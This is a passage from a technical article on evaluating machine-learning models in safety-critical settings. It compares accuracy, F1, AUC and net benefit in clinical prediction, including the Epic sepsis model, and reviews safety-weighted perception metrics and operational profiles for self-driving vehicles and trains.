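EC = (FN/n) × cost of a miss + (FP/n) × cost of a false alarm,

where n is the number of cases. The costs can stand for any kind of harm, and only the ratio between them affects which model comes out ahead. Take the two pedestrian detectors with the same 98% accuracy, one with 50 misses and 150 false alarms in 10,000 patches, the other with the reverse. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the first has an expected cost of 0.115 per patch and the second 0.305.

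The same costs determine when to act. If a patient has probability p of being ill, treating them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and not treating them has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the two expected costs are equal at p = 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and a doctor should treat anyone above that risk. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that, if a model's probabilities are calibrated, the best threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs.

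### The trade-offs inside accuracy, F1 and AUC

Ranking models by accuracy is equivalent to ranking them by expected cost when false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Flores and colleagues point out that in prostate cancer screening, this means rating erectile dysfunction from treatment as half as bad as death. The ratio is half rather than equal because a man whose cancer is found has to bear the treatment too. Anyone who selects a screening model by its accuracy accepts this ratio, though few patients or doctors would choose it.

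F1 weights misses relative to false alarms by a ratio that changes with the score. For a model with an F1 of F, one extra miss lowers the score as much as (2 − F)/F extra false alarms. At the pedestrian detector's F1 of 0.82, a miss counts as about 1.4 false alarms, while at an F1 of 0.2 it would count as nine. The weight on misses relative to false alarms therefore increases as F1 falls, regardless of how much harm the misses do.

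With AUC, the ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm depends on the model. David Hand showed in 2009 that, for calibrated models, AUC averages over thresholds, giving each a weight that depends on how often the model produces that score. If most of a model's scores are near 2%, a miss mostly counts as much as 49 false alarms in the AUC. If they cluster around 30%, a miss counts as much as about two. AUC can therefore apply different cost ratios to two models tested on the same patients. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) calls AUC "incoherent" for this reason, at least where each decision depends only on that case's own score.

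*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) reports that defenders of AUC consider Hand's assumptions unnatural and find AUC consistent under slightly different ones. AUC suits some decisions better than others. For example, a hospital with a fixed number of intensive-care beds has to rank its patients, and AUC is a reasonable summary of how well a model ranks them if nobody knows in advance how many beds will be free.

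Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, also reject the charge that AUC is misleading. They argue that it measures how well a model separates ill patients from healthy ones and was never meant to reflect costs. But they add that no AUC value is enough to make a model useful. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, but doctors who followed it would then advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

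Researchers still rely on these scores. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common metric at the two non-healthcare conferences and AUC at the healthcare conference.

### Measures designed for safety-critical systems

Gharib and Bondavalli (2019) made a similar complaint in *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems*. They argued that precision, recall and F1, which are standard in information retrieval (the field behind search engines), focus on correct predictions and put too little emphasis on misses and false alarms. This is partly overstated, since recall is one minus the miss rate. But recall does not measure how much harm a miss does, or show which of the model's answers a system can rely on.

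The paper proposed two thresholds in place of one. A score above the upper threshold means "yes", a score below the lower one means "no", and anything in between means "I do not know", so the system does not act on the prediction. Engineers would set the thresholds to keep the remaining errors within a tolerable hazard rate. Eight new rates would then describe the result, such as the share of real pedestrians for whom the model gives no usable answer. The paper did not test this on data or explain how to convert a share of test images into a hazard rate, which requires knowing how often the system encounters each case.

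In a follow-up, *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms*, Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli (2022) tested a simpler version with 12 classifiers on nine datasets of network attacks. Their motivating case was hackers taking control of a car. They treated every alarm as safe, even a false one, and set aside the ranges of scores in which misses occurred until the remaining misses made up no more than 1% of all cases. The share of predictions left is the "sufficiently safe prediction rate".

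In 43 of the 108 combinations, this rate was at least 90%. Of these 43, 36 were also among the 43 combinations with the best recall, but only six were among the 43 with the best accuracy. Besides the number of misses, how they were distributed across scores mattered. One classifier missed attacks in only 2% of cases, but those misses were spread across so many scores that 49% of its predictions were unusable.

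Gharib and colleagues report a serious weakness in their new rate. A model that labelled everything an attack scored 100%, with an accuracy of 31%. They recommend using the rate alongside ordinary metrics. A detector that never raised an alarm would also score 100% wherever attacks made up less than 1% of the traffic, because the limit applies to misses as a share of all cases. Expected cost would reveal the flaws in both models because it assigns a cost to each type of error.

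### Net benefit and decision curves

Doctors rarely put a number on the harm of a missed cancer, but they can often say at what risk they would operate. Net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, uses that risk to work out the ratio of costs:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where t is the risk at which one would act. Someone who would treat at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each patient who needs one, so each false alarm cancels out a ninth of a true positive.

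Suppose two tests each classify the same 1,000 patients as ill or healthy, and 100 of the patients are ill. Test A detects 80 of the ill patients and raises 270 false alarms. Test B detects 60 and raises 45.

| | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| False alarms | 270 | 45 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.915 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
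| Net benefit at t = 10% | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0 |
| Net benefit at t = 5% | 0.066 | 0.058 | 0.053 |

At a threshold of 10%, B is better than A and is worth as much as a test that finds 55 ill patients in 1,000 with no false alarms. At 5%, A is better. A finds 20 more patients than B but raises 225 more false alarms, or about 11 for each extra patient. That is too many at the 10% threshold, where a doctor would accept nine, but acceptable at 5%, where a doctor would accept 19. The two tests are equally good at a threshold of about 8.2%. B has the higher accuracy and F1 score regardless of the disease or treatment.

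A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one (always zero). *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model is better than treating no one if the share of flagged patients who are ill is above the threshold t, and better than treating everyone if the share of unflagged patients who are ill is below t. About 23% of the patients A flags are ill, so A does more harm than good for anyone whose threshold is higher than that.

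The net benefit curve can make a strong model look less impressive. ADNEX was tested on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a 10% threshold, it identified 414 of those 434 women and raised 164 false alarms. Its net benefit was 0.44, but giving every woman advanced surgery would have scored 0.43, because nearly half had cancer. The difference is equivalent to sparing about 13 women in 100 an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any more cancers. That gain is well worth having, but its size can't be inferred from the model's AUC of 0.91.

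### Guidance for clinical models

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) judges 32 measures on two conditions. The first is that predicting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. The second is that the measure either assesses only statistical performance or properly accounts for the costs of errors. Seventeen measures meet both conditions, and only F1 meets neither. The guidance recommends that researchers report AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the condition being predicted.

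ADNEX shows why the first condition matters. The model underestimated risk in the 894 women, so Van Calster and colleagues adjusted its probabilities to match the outcomes. The correction improved the probabilities but markedly lowered accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold. A developer maximising either score would have rejected it.

Reviewers also have a new tool for judging the quality and risk of bias of such studies, Moons, Damen and colleagues' *PROBAST+AI* (2025). But *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026) reports that decision curves are still uncommon in machine learning for heart surgery. When researchers did draw them, as in one comparison on a large national database, machine learning showed a modest advantage over the established risk score.

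### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have to evaluate eight people to find one with sepsis. Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from how sepsis and its onset were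 defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians intervened, so the model learned to predict cases they had already recognised.

In the study, about 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, against 5.4% of those without one. By Hoessly's rule, the alerts were therefore better than checking everyone or checking no one only if the minimum risk at which a hospital would evaluate a patient lay between those two figures. Even this range overstates the alerts' usefulness, because only 183 of the 843 cases the model found were patients who had not received timely antibiotics. If the alerts helped only those patients, staff had to deal with 38 alerts for each patient helped.

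In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. When the alert threshold was set to find 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly twice the share for the original model.

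Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Muting the model for eight hours after each alert reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate. The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. At Michigan they made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model would have warned of only about 42% of all cases.

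These results also show that AUC is a poor guide to usefulness. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, and Oregon Health & Science University had 0.85. But sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon, and 26% of flagged patients there had it, compared with 20% at MetroHealth. For a hospital that would act on a 10% risk of sepsis, the published figures give a net benefit of about 0.026 in Oregon and 0.006 at MetroHealth. Most of that difference is because Oregon had more sepsis to find, but its net benefit is still higher after dividing by the number of cases.

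As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

### Objections to net benefit

The harm of an error varies with the patient, the doctor and the health system. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%, which means accepting from 19 down to 1.5 unnecessary advanced operations per cancer. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold t is unrelated to real harms and benefits.

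Advocates reply that this is why they draw a curve. If one model is ahead over the whole plausible range, the disagreement does not affect the choice. If the curves cross, as they do for A and B, the hospital can see from them that its choice depends on the threshold, which it then has to settle. For those who cannot decide on a threshold, Flores and colleagues average the expected cost over the plausible range only. This single number is convenient for comparing many models, but it can hide a crossing. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models that guide a continuum of decisions, where no single threshold applies. On the road, the cost of a miss varies with distance and speed, so researchers have developed scores based on geometry or on the car's planned path.

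Some people object that certain harms do not belong on a common scale. The usual answer is that every threshold already trades one harm against another, and net benefit only makes the rate of exchange explicit. This answer is convincing when the same patient faces both the missed tumour and the needless operation, but weaker when the two harms fall on different people, such as a car's passengers and pedestrians.

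Aviation avoids trading one type of error against the other by setting separate limits for missing alerts and unnecessary ones. Van Calster and colleagues see no basis for such limits in medicine, because requiring 90% sensitivity (the medical term for recall) can imply very different thresholds in different populations. Their criticism applies to round numbers, but not to limits that engineers derive from a tolerable rate of harm. Engineers can still use expected cost to choose among the models that meet those limits.

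Net benefit also assumes that staff act on every alert. If they ignored alerts at random, every model would lose the same share of its benefit and the ranking would not change, but staff may well trust a model less when most of its alerts are false. In the example above, A raises 350 alerts and B raises 105. At a threshold of 5%, A loses its lead if staff respond to its alerts less than about 88% as often as to B's. A hospital can account for the time staff spend on false alarms when it sets the threshold, but it has to measure how they respond to each model's alerts.

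Acting on predictions can itself cause harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can keep good discrimination and calibration after deployment and still make patients worse off. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly, those patients do badly, and the prediction looks correct. A decision curve drawn from the same records would count these cases in the model's favour. Researchers have to compare patients' outcomes with and without the model to find the harm.

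## Scoring perception errors by the danger to the vehicle

Expected cost gives every miss the same weight, whatever the object's distance or the car's speed. It also leaves out objects that the car detects in slightly the wrong place. Several research groups have therefore proposed scores that weigh each perception error by the harm it could do to the car or the people around it.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary truck whose rear is 20 metres ahead. Two detectors each report a box of the right size, but one places it 1.6 metres too near and the other 1.6 metres too far. If the car plans to stop one metre short of the box, it stops 2.6 metres behind the truck with the first detector and hits the truck with the second. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of boxes to show that standard scores can rate a dangerous error and a harmless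 one the same.

### How standard benchmarks score a box

Intersection over union (IoU) is the volume shared by the predicted box and the true box, divided by the total volume they cover together. Each of the two predicted boxes overlaps the truck along 8.4 metres and covers 11.6 metres together with it, so both have an IoU of 0.72.

Many benchmarks use IoU to decide whether a detection is correct. KITTI, an early driving dataset, requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve over all confidence thresholds. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes such as cars and pedestrians.

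The nuScenes dataset, a collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, has a different rule. A detection is correct if the centre of the box is close enough to the centre of the object. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines the resulting mAP with the accuracy of the correct detections:

NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, E))] / 10,

where E stands for each of five average errors, in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. Both boxes have a position error of 1.6 metres, so NDS does not separate them either.

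### Geometric scores

The side of the truck that faces the car matters most for avoiding a collision. In *USC*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) turned this into two requirements, which they call uncompromising spatial constraints. Seen from the car, the predicted box must cover the whole object and be no farther away than the object.

They measure coverage in the camera view, as the share of the object's outline that the box covers:

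IoGT = area(P ∩ G) / area(G),

where P is the predicted box, G the true one, and IoGT is short for intersection over ground truth. Distance enters through three points on each box, as seen from above: the closest to the car, the leftmost and the rightmost. For each point they compute

r = true distance / max(predicted distance, true distance),

which is 1 if the prediction is no farther than the truth and below 1 otherwise. The average distance ratio (ADR) is the geometric mean of the three values of r, and the score is USC = IoGT × ADR. (The 2026 paper prints the ratio with a maximum that would reward boxes for being too near and never penalise them for being too far. The earlier formula is the right one.)

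The box that is too near covers the truck completely and gets a USC of 1. The other box has an ADR of about 0.93. It looks smaller from the car, so it covers only 86% of the truck's outline. Its USC is 0.79.

USC applies only to detections that match a real object, so missed objects and false alarms do not affect it. A detector could even raise its average by dropping the objects it places worst. Liao and colleagues therefore average USC over all matches and classes, which gives mAUSC, and combine it with the standard score:

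NDS-USC = (NDS + mAUSC) / 2.

The NDS half also discourages a detector from drawing enormous boxes, which would satisfy both constraints but make the car brake for empty road.

Once a box meets the constraints, USC cannot distinguish it from a better one. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, proposed a finer measure, the ego-centric IoU, in which parts of the object near the car count for more. Each point has the weight

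w = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α,

and a larger α increases the emphasis on the near side. EC-IoU is the weighted area of the overlap, divided by the weighted area of the object plus the area of the box outside it. With α = 2, the box that is too near scores 0.77 and the one that is too far 0.67, so a matching threshold of 0.7 would accept only the safer one. For distant objects the weights become nearly equal, and EC-IoU approaches ordinary IoU.

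Delay can also put an object in the wrong place. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels seven metres in the half-second that a slow detector may need. Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, proposed a version of AP that compares each detection with where the object will be when the detector finishes. A second version rejects any box whose near side is more than half a metre too far away, but accepts one that is too close by the same amount. They tested both in nuPlan, a driving simulation, by adding errors to perfect detections. As they increased the delay or rotated the boxes, the car drove worse and the new scores fell, while mAP stayed at 100.

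Geometric scores can reveal problems that mAP misses. Liao and colleagues (2026) examined a system that combines a car's sensors with sensors at an intersection. Adding roadside lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to the car's own lidar raised mAP from 57.0 to 67.5. When they matched boxes by EC-IoU instead, the score rose only from 55.1 to 55.8, because the combined system tended to place objects slightly too far from the car. When the system used cameras as well as lidar, most of the gain remained.

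### Criticality scores

A geometric score treats a parked truck the same as one about to cross the car's path if both are in the same place. Criticality scores also account for speed, direction and likely injuries.

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025; first presented at a conference in 2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, start with ordinary scores for detection and tracking and reduce them when a detector misses something dangerous. For each moment of a drive, they predict where all road users will be over slightly more than the time the car needs to stop. A missed object is critical if it is predicted to come closer than the safe distance given by RSS, a formal model of driving. They then estimate the impact speed and multiply the score by 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones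 and 0 for a probable death. If several critical objects are missed, the worst one determines the factor. Late detections lower the score further.

Volk and colleagues increased the recorded speeds in a KITTI street scene to create a hypothetical collision with a cyclist. A detector found five of the nine objects in the scene with no false alarms, giving a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%, but it missed the cyclist, so its safety score was 0. On unaltered KITTI drives, Faster-RCNN had a much higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48).

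Members of the same group later replaced the four fixed factors with a continuous scale. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply how critical an object is by how severe a collision with it would be. For a vehicle on a collision course, criticality depends on the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5))).

This gives a value of almost 1 at one second, 0.5 at two and a half seconds and almost 0 at four. Near misses and traffic from behind can also raise the value, and a pedestrian within about five metres always counts as fully critical. EPSM estimates severity using models fitted to accident records. In these models, a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 50 kilometres an hour has about a 5% chance of dying and an 80% chance of being killed or seriously injured, which EPSM converts to a severity of 0.64. In the final score, the most dangerous error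 has a weight of 16, the second most dangerous a weight of 4 and all others a weight of 1.

EPSM also covers lane detection. Missing a car in the next lane may do no harm while the vehicle stays in its own lane, but it becomes dangerous if the lane detector misplaces the boundary and the vehicle drifts across it. Gamerdinger and colleagues combine the object and lane scores with a formula that stays close to the lower of the two, then subtract a penalty if a missed object lies inside the detected lane.

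EPSM was tested on 159 simulated accidents, using artificial detectors with realistic error rates. The average F1 for objects was 0.974, but the average EPSM was 0.552. In one scenario, the detector missed a car approaching from the left. As the car came closer, the object part of EPSM fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. These results confirm that EPSM responds to danger as its designers intended, but they do not establish that it predicts crashes, because every test scenario contained one. Volk and colleagues did not compare their metric with driving results either.

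A score of 0.55 is also hard to interpret. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors in physical units instead. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any time during the miss. If the object moves at a constant speed, the required deceleration is

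a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t)),

where v is the speed at which the car is closing in, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. A car closing at 14 metres a second on a stopped vehicle needs 2.7 m/s² if the vehicle is 40 metres away, which is moderate braking. At 20 metres it needs 6.2 m/s², an emergency stop. For a false alarm, they multiply the average braking by its duration to get the speed the car would lose for no reason. One phantom object that persisted for 19 seconds would have cost 7.2 metres a second.

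Kaul and colleagues applied this to three detectors on two datasets and found that between 65% and 93% of errors were below their thresholds for a critical error. The units also make a trade-off between detectors visible. In detecting cars on nuScenes, BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, caused less than a tenth as much needless speed loss as the older AB3DMOT, but the cars it missed required about 30% more braking in total.

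The weak point is the test for whether a collision is possible. It allows for any plausible acceleration or swerve but ignores lanes, so it classed 98% of the misses as possible collisions. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars it rated as critical were not in the vehicle's path, and half of those were more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter test, which assumes that everyone keeps moving as before, classed only 2% of the misses as possible collisions. Kaul and colleagues recommend their metrics for finding errors worth a closer look, not for certifying a vehicle.

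### Comparing the plans

Another way to find out whether an error matters is to give the detections to a planner, the software that chooses the car's path, and check whether the path changes. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on more than a million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will go. Its output is a map of probabilities for each quarter-second of the next four seconds. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

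PKL = Σ Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x)),

where p(x) is the probability that the car will be at position x given the true objects, q(x) is the same probability given the detections, and the sums run over positions and times. A perfect detector has a PKL of 0.

For example, a planner that can only stop or drive on might stop with a probability of 95% when a pedestrian is crossing. If the detector misses the pedestrian, that probability drops to 5%, and the divergence is 2.65. Missing a parked car down a side street might change the probability of stopping from 95% to 94%, a divergence of about 0.001. Nobody has to decide in advance how much distance or speed should count, because the planner has learned which objects affect driving.

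Philion and colleagues chose 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS disagreed about which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, and asked online workers to judge. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. Some workers' comments suggested they had not fully understood the task, and agreement with human intuition is only indirect evidence about crashes.

PKL measures how much a plan changes, whether or not the change is dangerous. In the example with two options, a phantom pedestrian who raises the probability of stopping from 5% to 95% also produces a divergence of 2.65, the same as the missed pedestrian. PKL can also give a good score despite errors that do not affect the plan. One detector received its best score while the vehicle was waiting at a traffic light, although it reported several people who did not exist.

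All such scores depend on the planner. A cautious planner may slow down for an uncertain object that a bolder one would pass at full speed, so the same mistake can change one plan and not the other. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which develops a later metric of this kind, recommends verifying the planner first and comparing scores only if they come from the same planner. This dependence is a serious limitation for a public benchmark, but it matters less to a company comparing detectors for its own car, provided it repeats the evaluation whenever it changes the planner.

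### Do the scores predict collisions?

A useful score should be better for detectors that cause fewer crashes. Two groups have tested whether scores meet this standard by putting detectors into simulated cars and correlating each score with the collisions that followed. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores and collisions fall on a straight line when plotted against each other.

| Score | Liao and colleagues (12 camera detectors) | Schreier and colleagues (16 lidar detectors) |
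|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 | 0.903 |
| NDS | 0.806 | 0.907 |
| mAUSC | 0.814 | not tested |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 | not tested |
| mAP weighted towards nearby objects | not tested | 0.955 |
| Average distance between plans | not tested | 0.770 |
| Distance between the plans' end points | not tested | 0.653 |

The figures in the first column come from the *USC* paper. Liao and colleagues used the Prescan simulator to model a car that drives itself to a parking space and a pedestrian who crosses its path. The car brakes fully whenever it detects an object within braking range. They ran each detector 100 times, varying the pedestrian, the timing and the light.

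NDS-USC's lead is less certain than it appears in the table. With 12 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for its correlation runs from about 0.75 to 0.98, and the interval for mAP from about 0.21 to 0.91. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the detectors were independent, and ten of the 12 were retrained versions of the same model. The collision rates are also uncertain. A rate of 20% measured over 100 runs has a standard error of four percentage points. The car also used such a simple braking rule that errors in distance probably mattered more than they would in traffic.

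The second column is from *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* by Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023). They trained eight types of detector, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and drove all 16 versions along 36 busy urban routes in the CARLA simulator. Plain mAP predicted collisions almost as well here as NDS-USC had in the car park. One likely reason is that these detectors differed more in quality. Almost any sensible score will rank detectors correctly when some are clearly better than others, so a specialised score is more useful when they are close in quality.

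Giving more weight to nearby objects raised the correlation with collisions to 0.955. But it lowered the correlation with CARLA's overall driving score, which also rewards the car for completing its route, because the weighting favours overcautious cars. A much simpler change to mAP may therefore provide part of the benefit of the geometric scores.

The planner-based scores did worst, even though Schreier and colleagues computed them with the same planner that drove the car, which should have helped. They measured the distance between the two plans and did not test PKL itself. Averaging that distance over a whole route may hide the few deviations that lead to a crash among many harmless ones. The ranking could also differ with another planner, since the study used only one.

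Offline scores correlate less with driving performance for models that turn camera images directly into driving decisions. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that a model's average error in predicting an expert driver's actions was only very weakly related to how well it drove. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the best new score had a correlation of 0.69 with CARLA's driving score, compared with 0.22 for one earlier score. A small mistake by such a model can take the car to a position that never occurs in the recorded data, so an offline test cannot measure how the model would drive from there.

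### Training a driving model with EC-IoU

If a geometric score measures something that matters for safety, training a model to improve that score should reduce collisions. In 2026, Liao and colleagues added EC-IoU to the training objective of SparseDrive, a model that detects objects and plans a path in a single network. They left the rest of the training unchanged and averaged the results of ten runs.

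The collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.086% with α = 2, and to 0.078% with α = 4, a reduction of nearly 30%. NDS fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%, while EC-IoU improved from 42.5% to 43.3%. A developer who selected the model by NDS would have kept the version with more collisions. These results support the geometric approach better than a correlation does, because only the training objective had changed.

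The test counts these collisions by checking how often the model's planned path overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users. The car never follows the path, in traffic or in a simulator, and other road users don't react to it. The result also depends on details of the calculation. *DriveMamba* (2026) describes flaws in earlier versions of this test and corrects them by estimating the car's heading along the path and checking whether the car's outline overlaps with an obstacle.

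The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 annotated frames, so the percentages amount to a drop from roughly seven frames with a collision to five in each run. Neighbouring frames are only half a second apart and can show the same incident. Ten runs reduce the effect of chance in training, but they all use the same recorded drives. The improvement is encouraging, and a natural next step would be a test in a simulator where other drivers react.

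### Hand-set weights, rare failures and the missing rate

Many of the numbers in these metrics are choices. NDS-USC weights its two halves equally, EPSM counts the worst error 16 times, and Volk and colleagues give a probable serious injury a factor of 0.5. The labels are choices too. Volk and colleagues call a score of 0.5 "good", while Gamerdinger and colleagues call it "bad", although both describe it as a low probability of minor injuries.

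Like accuracy and F1, mAP has weights. It gives every object of a class the same weight, which is harder to justify than most alternatives. A team choosing between detectors can vary the weights to see whether its choice changes, but it cannot derive a passing score from the weights.

A single score can also hide a rare failure. Suppose a detector never recognises people in wheelchairs, who make up one in a thousand pedestrians in the test set. Its AP for pedestrians falls by about 0.001. Because nuScenes has ten classes, mAP falls by 0.0001 and NDS-USC by only 0.000025. An improvement of 0.00005 in the average USC of the objects the detector finds would cancel out that drop. EPSM would penalise such a miss heavily in the frame where it happens, but its average over many frames could still look acceptable. In the test on simulated accidents, the average was 0.552 and the lowest value was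 0.012.

None of these metrics gives a collision rate per mile or per hour. A high correlation with collisions is not enough to calculate one, because the correlation would be the same if every detector in the study had caused ten times as many collisions.

In a 2026 study, Liao and colleagues estimated that adding roadside sensors to an intersection with some self-driving traffic would prevent 2.81 of an assumed 5.48 collisions a year, or 51%. To convert a gain in mAP into a number of collisions, they needed to know how much collisions vary between detectors. They instead used the square root of the yearly count, which is how much the count would vary by chance from year to year with the same detectors. As a result, the estimate depends on the unit of time. The same formula applied to collisions per decade would have predicted a 16% reduction. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis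 rests on strong assumptions and call for simulations and long-term field studies to replace it.

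## Weighting failures by how often each condition occurs

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes two testers who measure the accuracy of the same image classifier, which recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 photos of cats and 100 of dogs and gets 94%. The other uses 100 photos of cats and 900 of dogs and gets 86%. Both did their work properly, but neither figure applies to Germany, where the customer will use the classifier and there are about four cats for every three dogs. With that mix, the accuracy is 90.7%.

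Both testers can find this out without new photos by calculating the accuracy for cats and dogs separately, then weighting the results by 4/7 and 3/7. However, the correction makes the estimate less precise. The tester with only 100 cats now relies on them for more than half the result, so those 1,000 photos are less informative than 500 taken in the right proportions.

The same weighting works for any set of conditions:

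failure rate = Σ p(c) × f(c),

where p(c) is how often condition c occurs in use and f(c) is the failure rate within it. The frequencies p(c) make up the operational profile. Pai used the same sum to give an aircraft's sign detector a failure probability, with single images in place of conditions. The driving scores in the previous section contain no such frequencies, which is one reason why none of them gives a collision rate.

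Engineers have long tested conventional software against an operational profile, and industry standards support the practice. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) knew of only two earlier studies that had done so for machine learning. One difficulty is that a camera hardly ever records exactly the same image twice, so engineers have to decide which images belong to the same condition before they can count how often it occurs.

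### Building a profile for automatic trains

Wiesbrock's main example is a self-driving train that must detect signals and obstacles. An ontology describes the train's ODD as a structured list of the things that can appear and their possible properties. A stretch of track, for instance, consists of three to seven parts, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Lengths and curvatures fall into bands such as "short" or "almost straight". Choosing one band for every property defines an abstract test case, which a simulator can turn into a scene by picking exact values at random within the bands. Wiesbrock adds a probability to each combination of bands and calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology.

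Engineers still have to choose the conditions on the list. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, start from a hazard, such as a self-parking car colliding with a hidden pedestrian. They trace its causes with a fault tree and note the conditions that contribute to each cause. They then give each condition measurable limits, which lets two teams count the same thing. Rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the densest of five grades of fog reduces visibility to less than 60 metres.

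They also refine the limits with a decision tree trained on simulated drives. An engineer should check the rules it learns. One published rule puts the car outside its ODD when the sun is low and the vehicle's lighting is brighter than about 60 lux, which may be an accident of the simulated sample.

Frequencies for single conditions are fairly easy to find. Weather services publish how often it rains, and railway institutes may know what share of lines is urban. Frequencies for combinations are harder to get, because conditions tend to occur together and the single frequencies can't simply be multiplied. Suppose that 30% of a detector's encounters with people happen at night and 10% happen in fog, and that it misses 40% of people on foggy nights but 5% otherwise. If fog is equally likely by day and by night, foggy nights make up 3% of encounters and the overall miss rate is about 6%. If the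 same amount of fog occurs only at night, foggy nights make up 10% of encounters and the miss rate is 8.5%.

The usual tool for such dependencies is a Bayesian network, which needs a table of each condition's probability for every combination of the conditions it depends on. These tables would be impossible to maintain for a whole railway. Wiesbrock asks modellers only for the frequency of each condition on its own (its marginal frequency) and a short description of each dependency. The description can be a rule, such as no snow in warm weather, or a curve, such as temperature rising until midday and then falling. An algorithm then finds the joint distribution that reproduces the marginal frequencies exactly and stays as close as possible to the described dependency. A noise setting loosens the link so that, for example, fog can occasionally occur while the sun is high. If someone changes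 a frequency or splits a band, the algorithm recalculates the rest.

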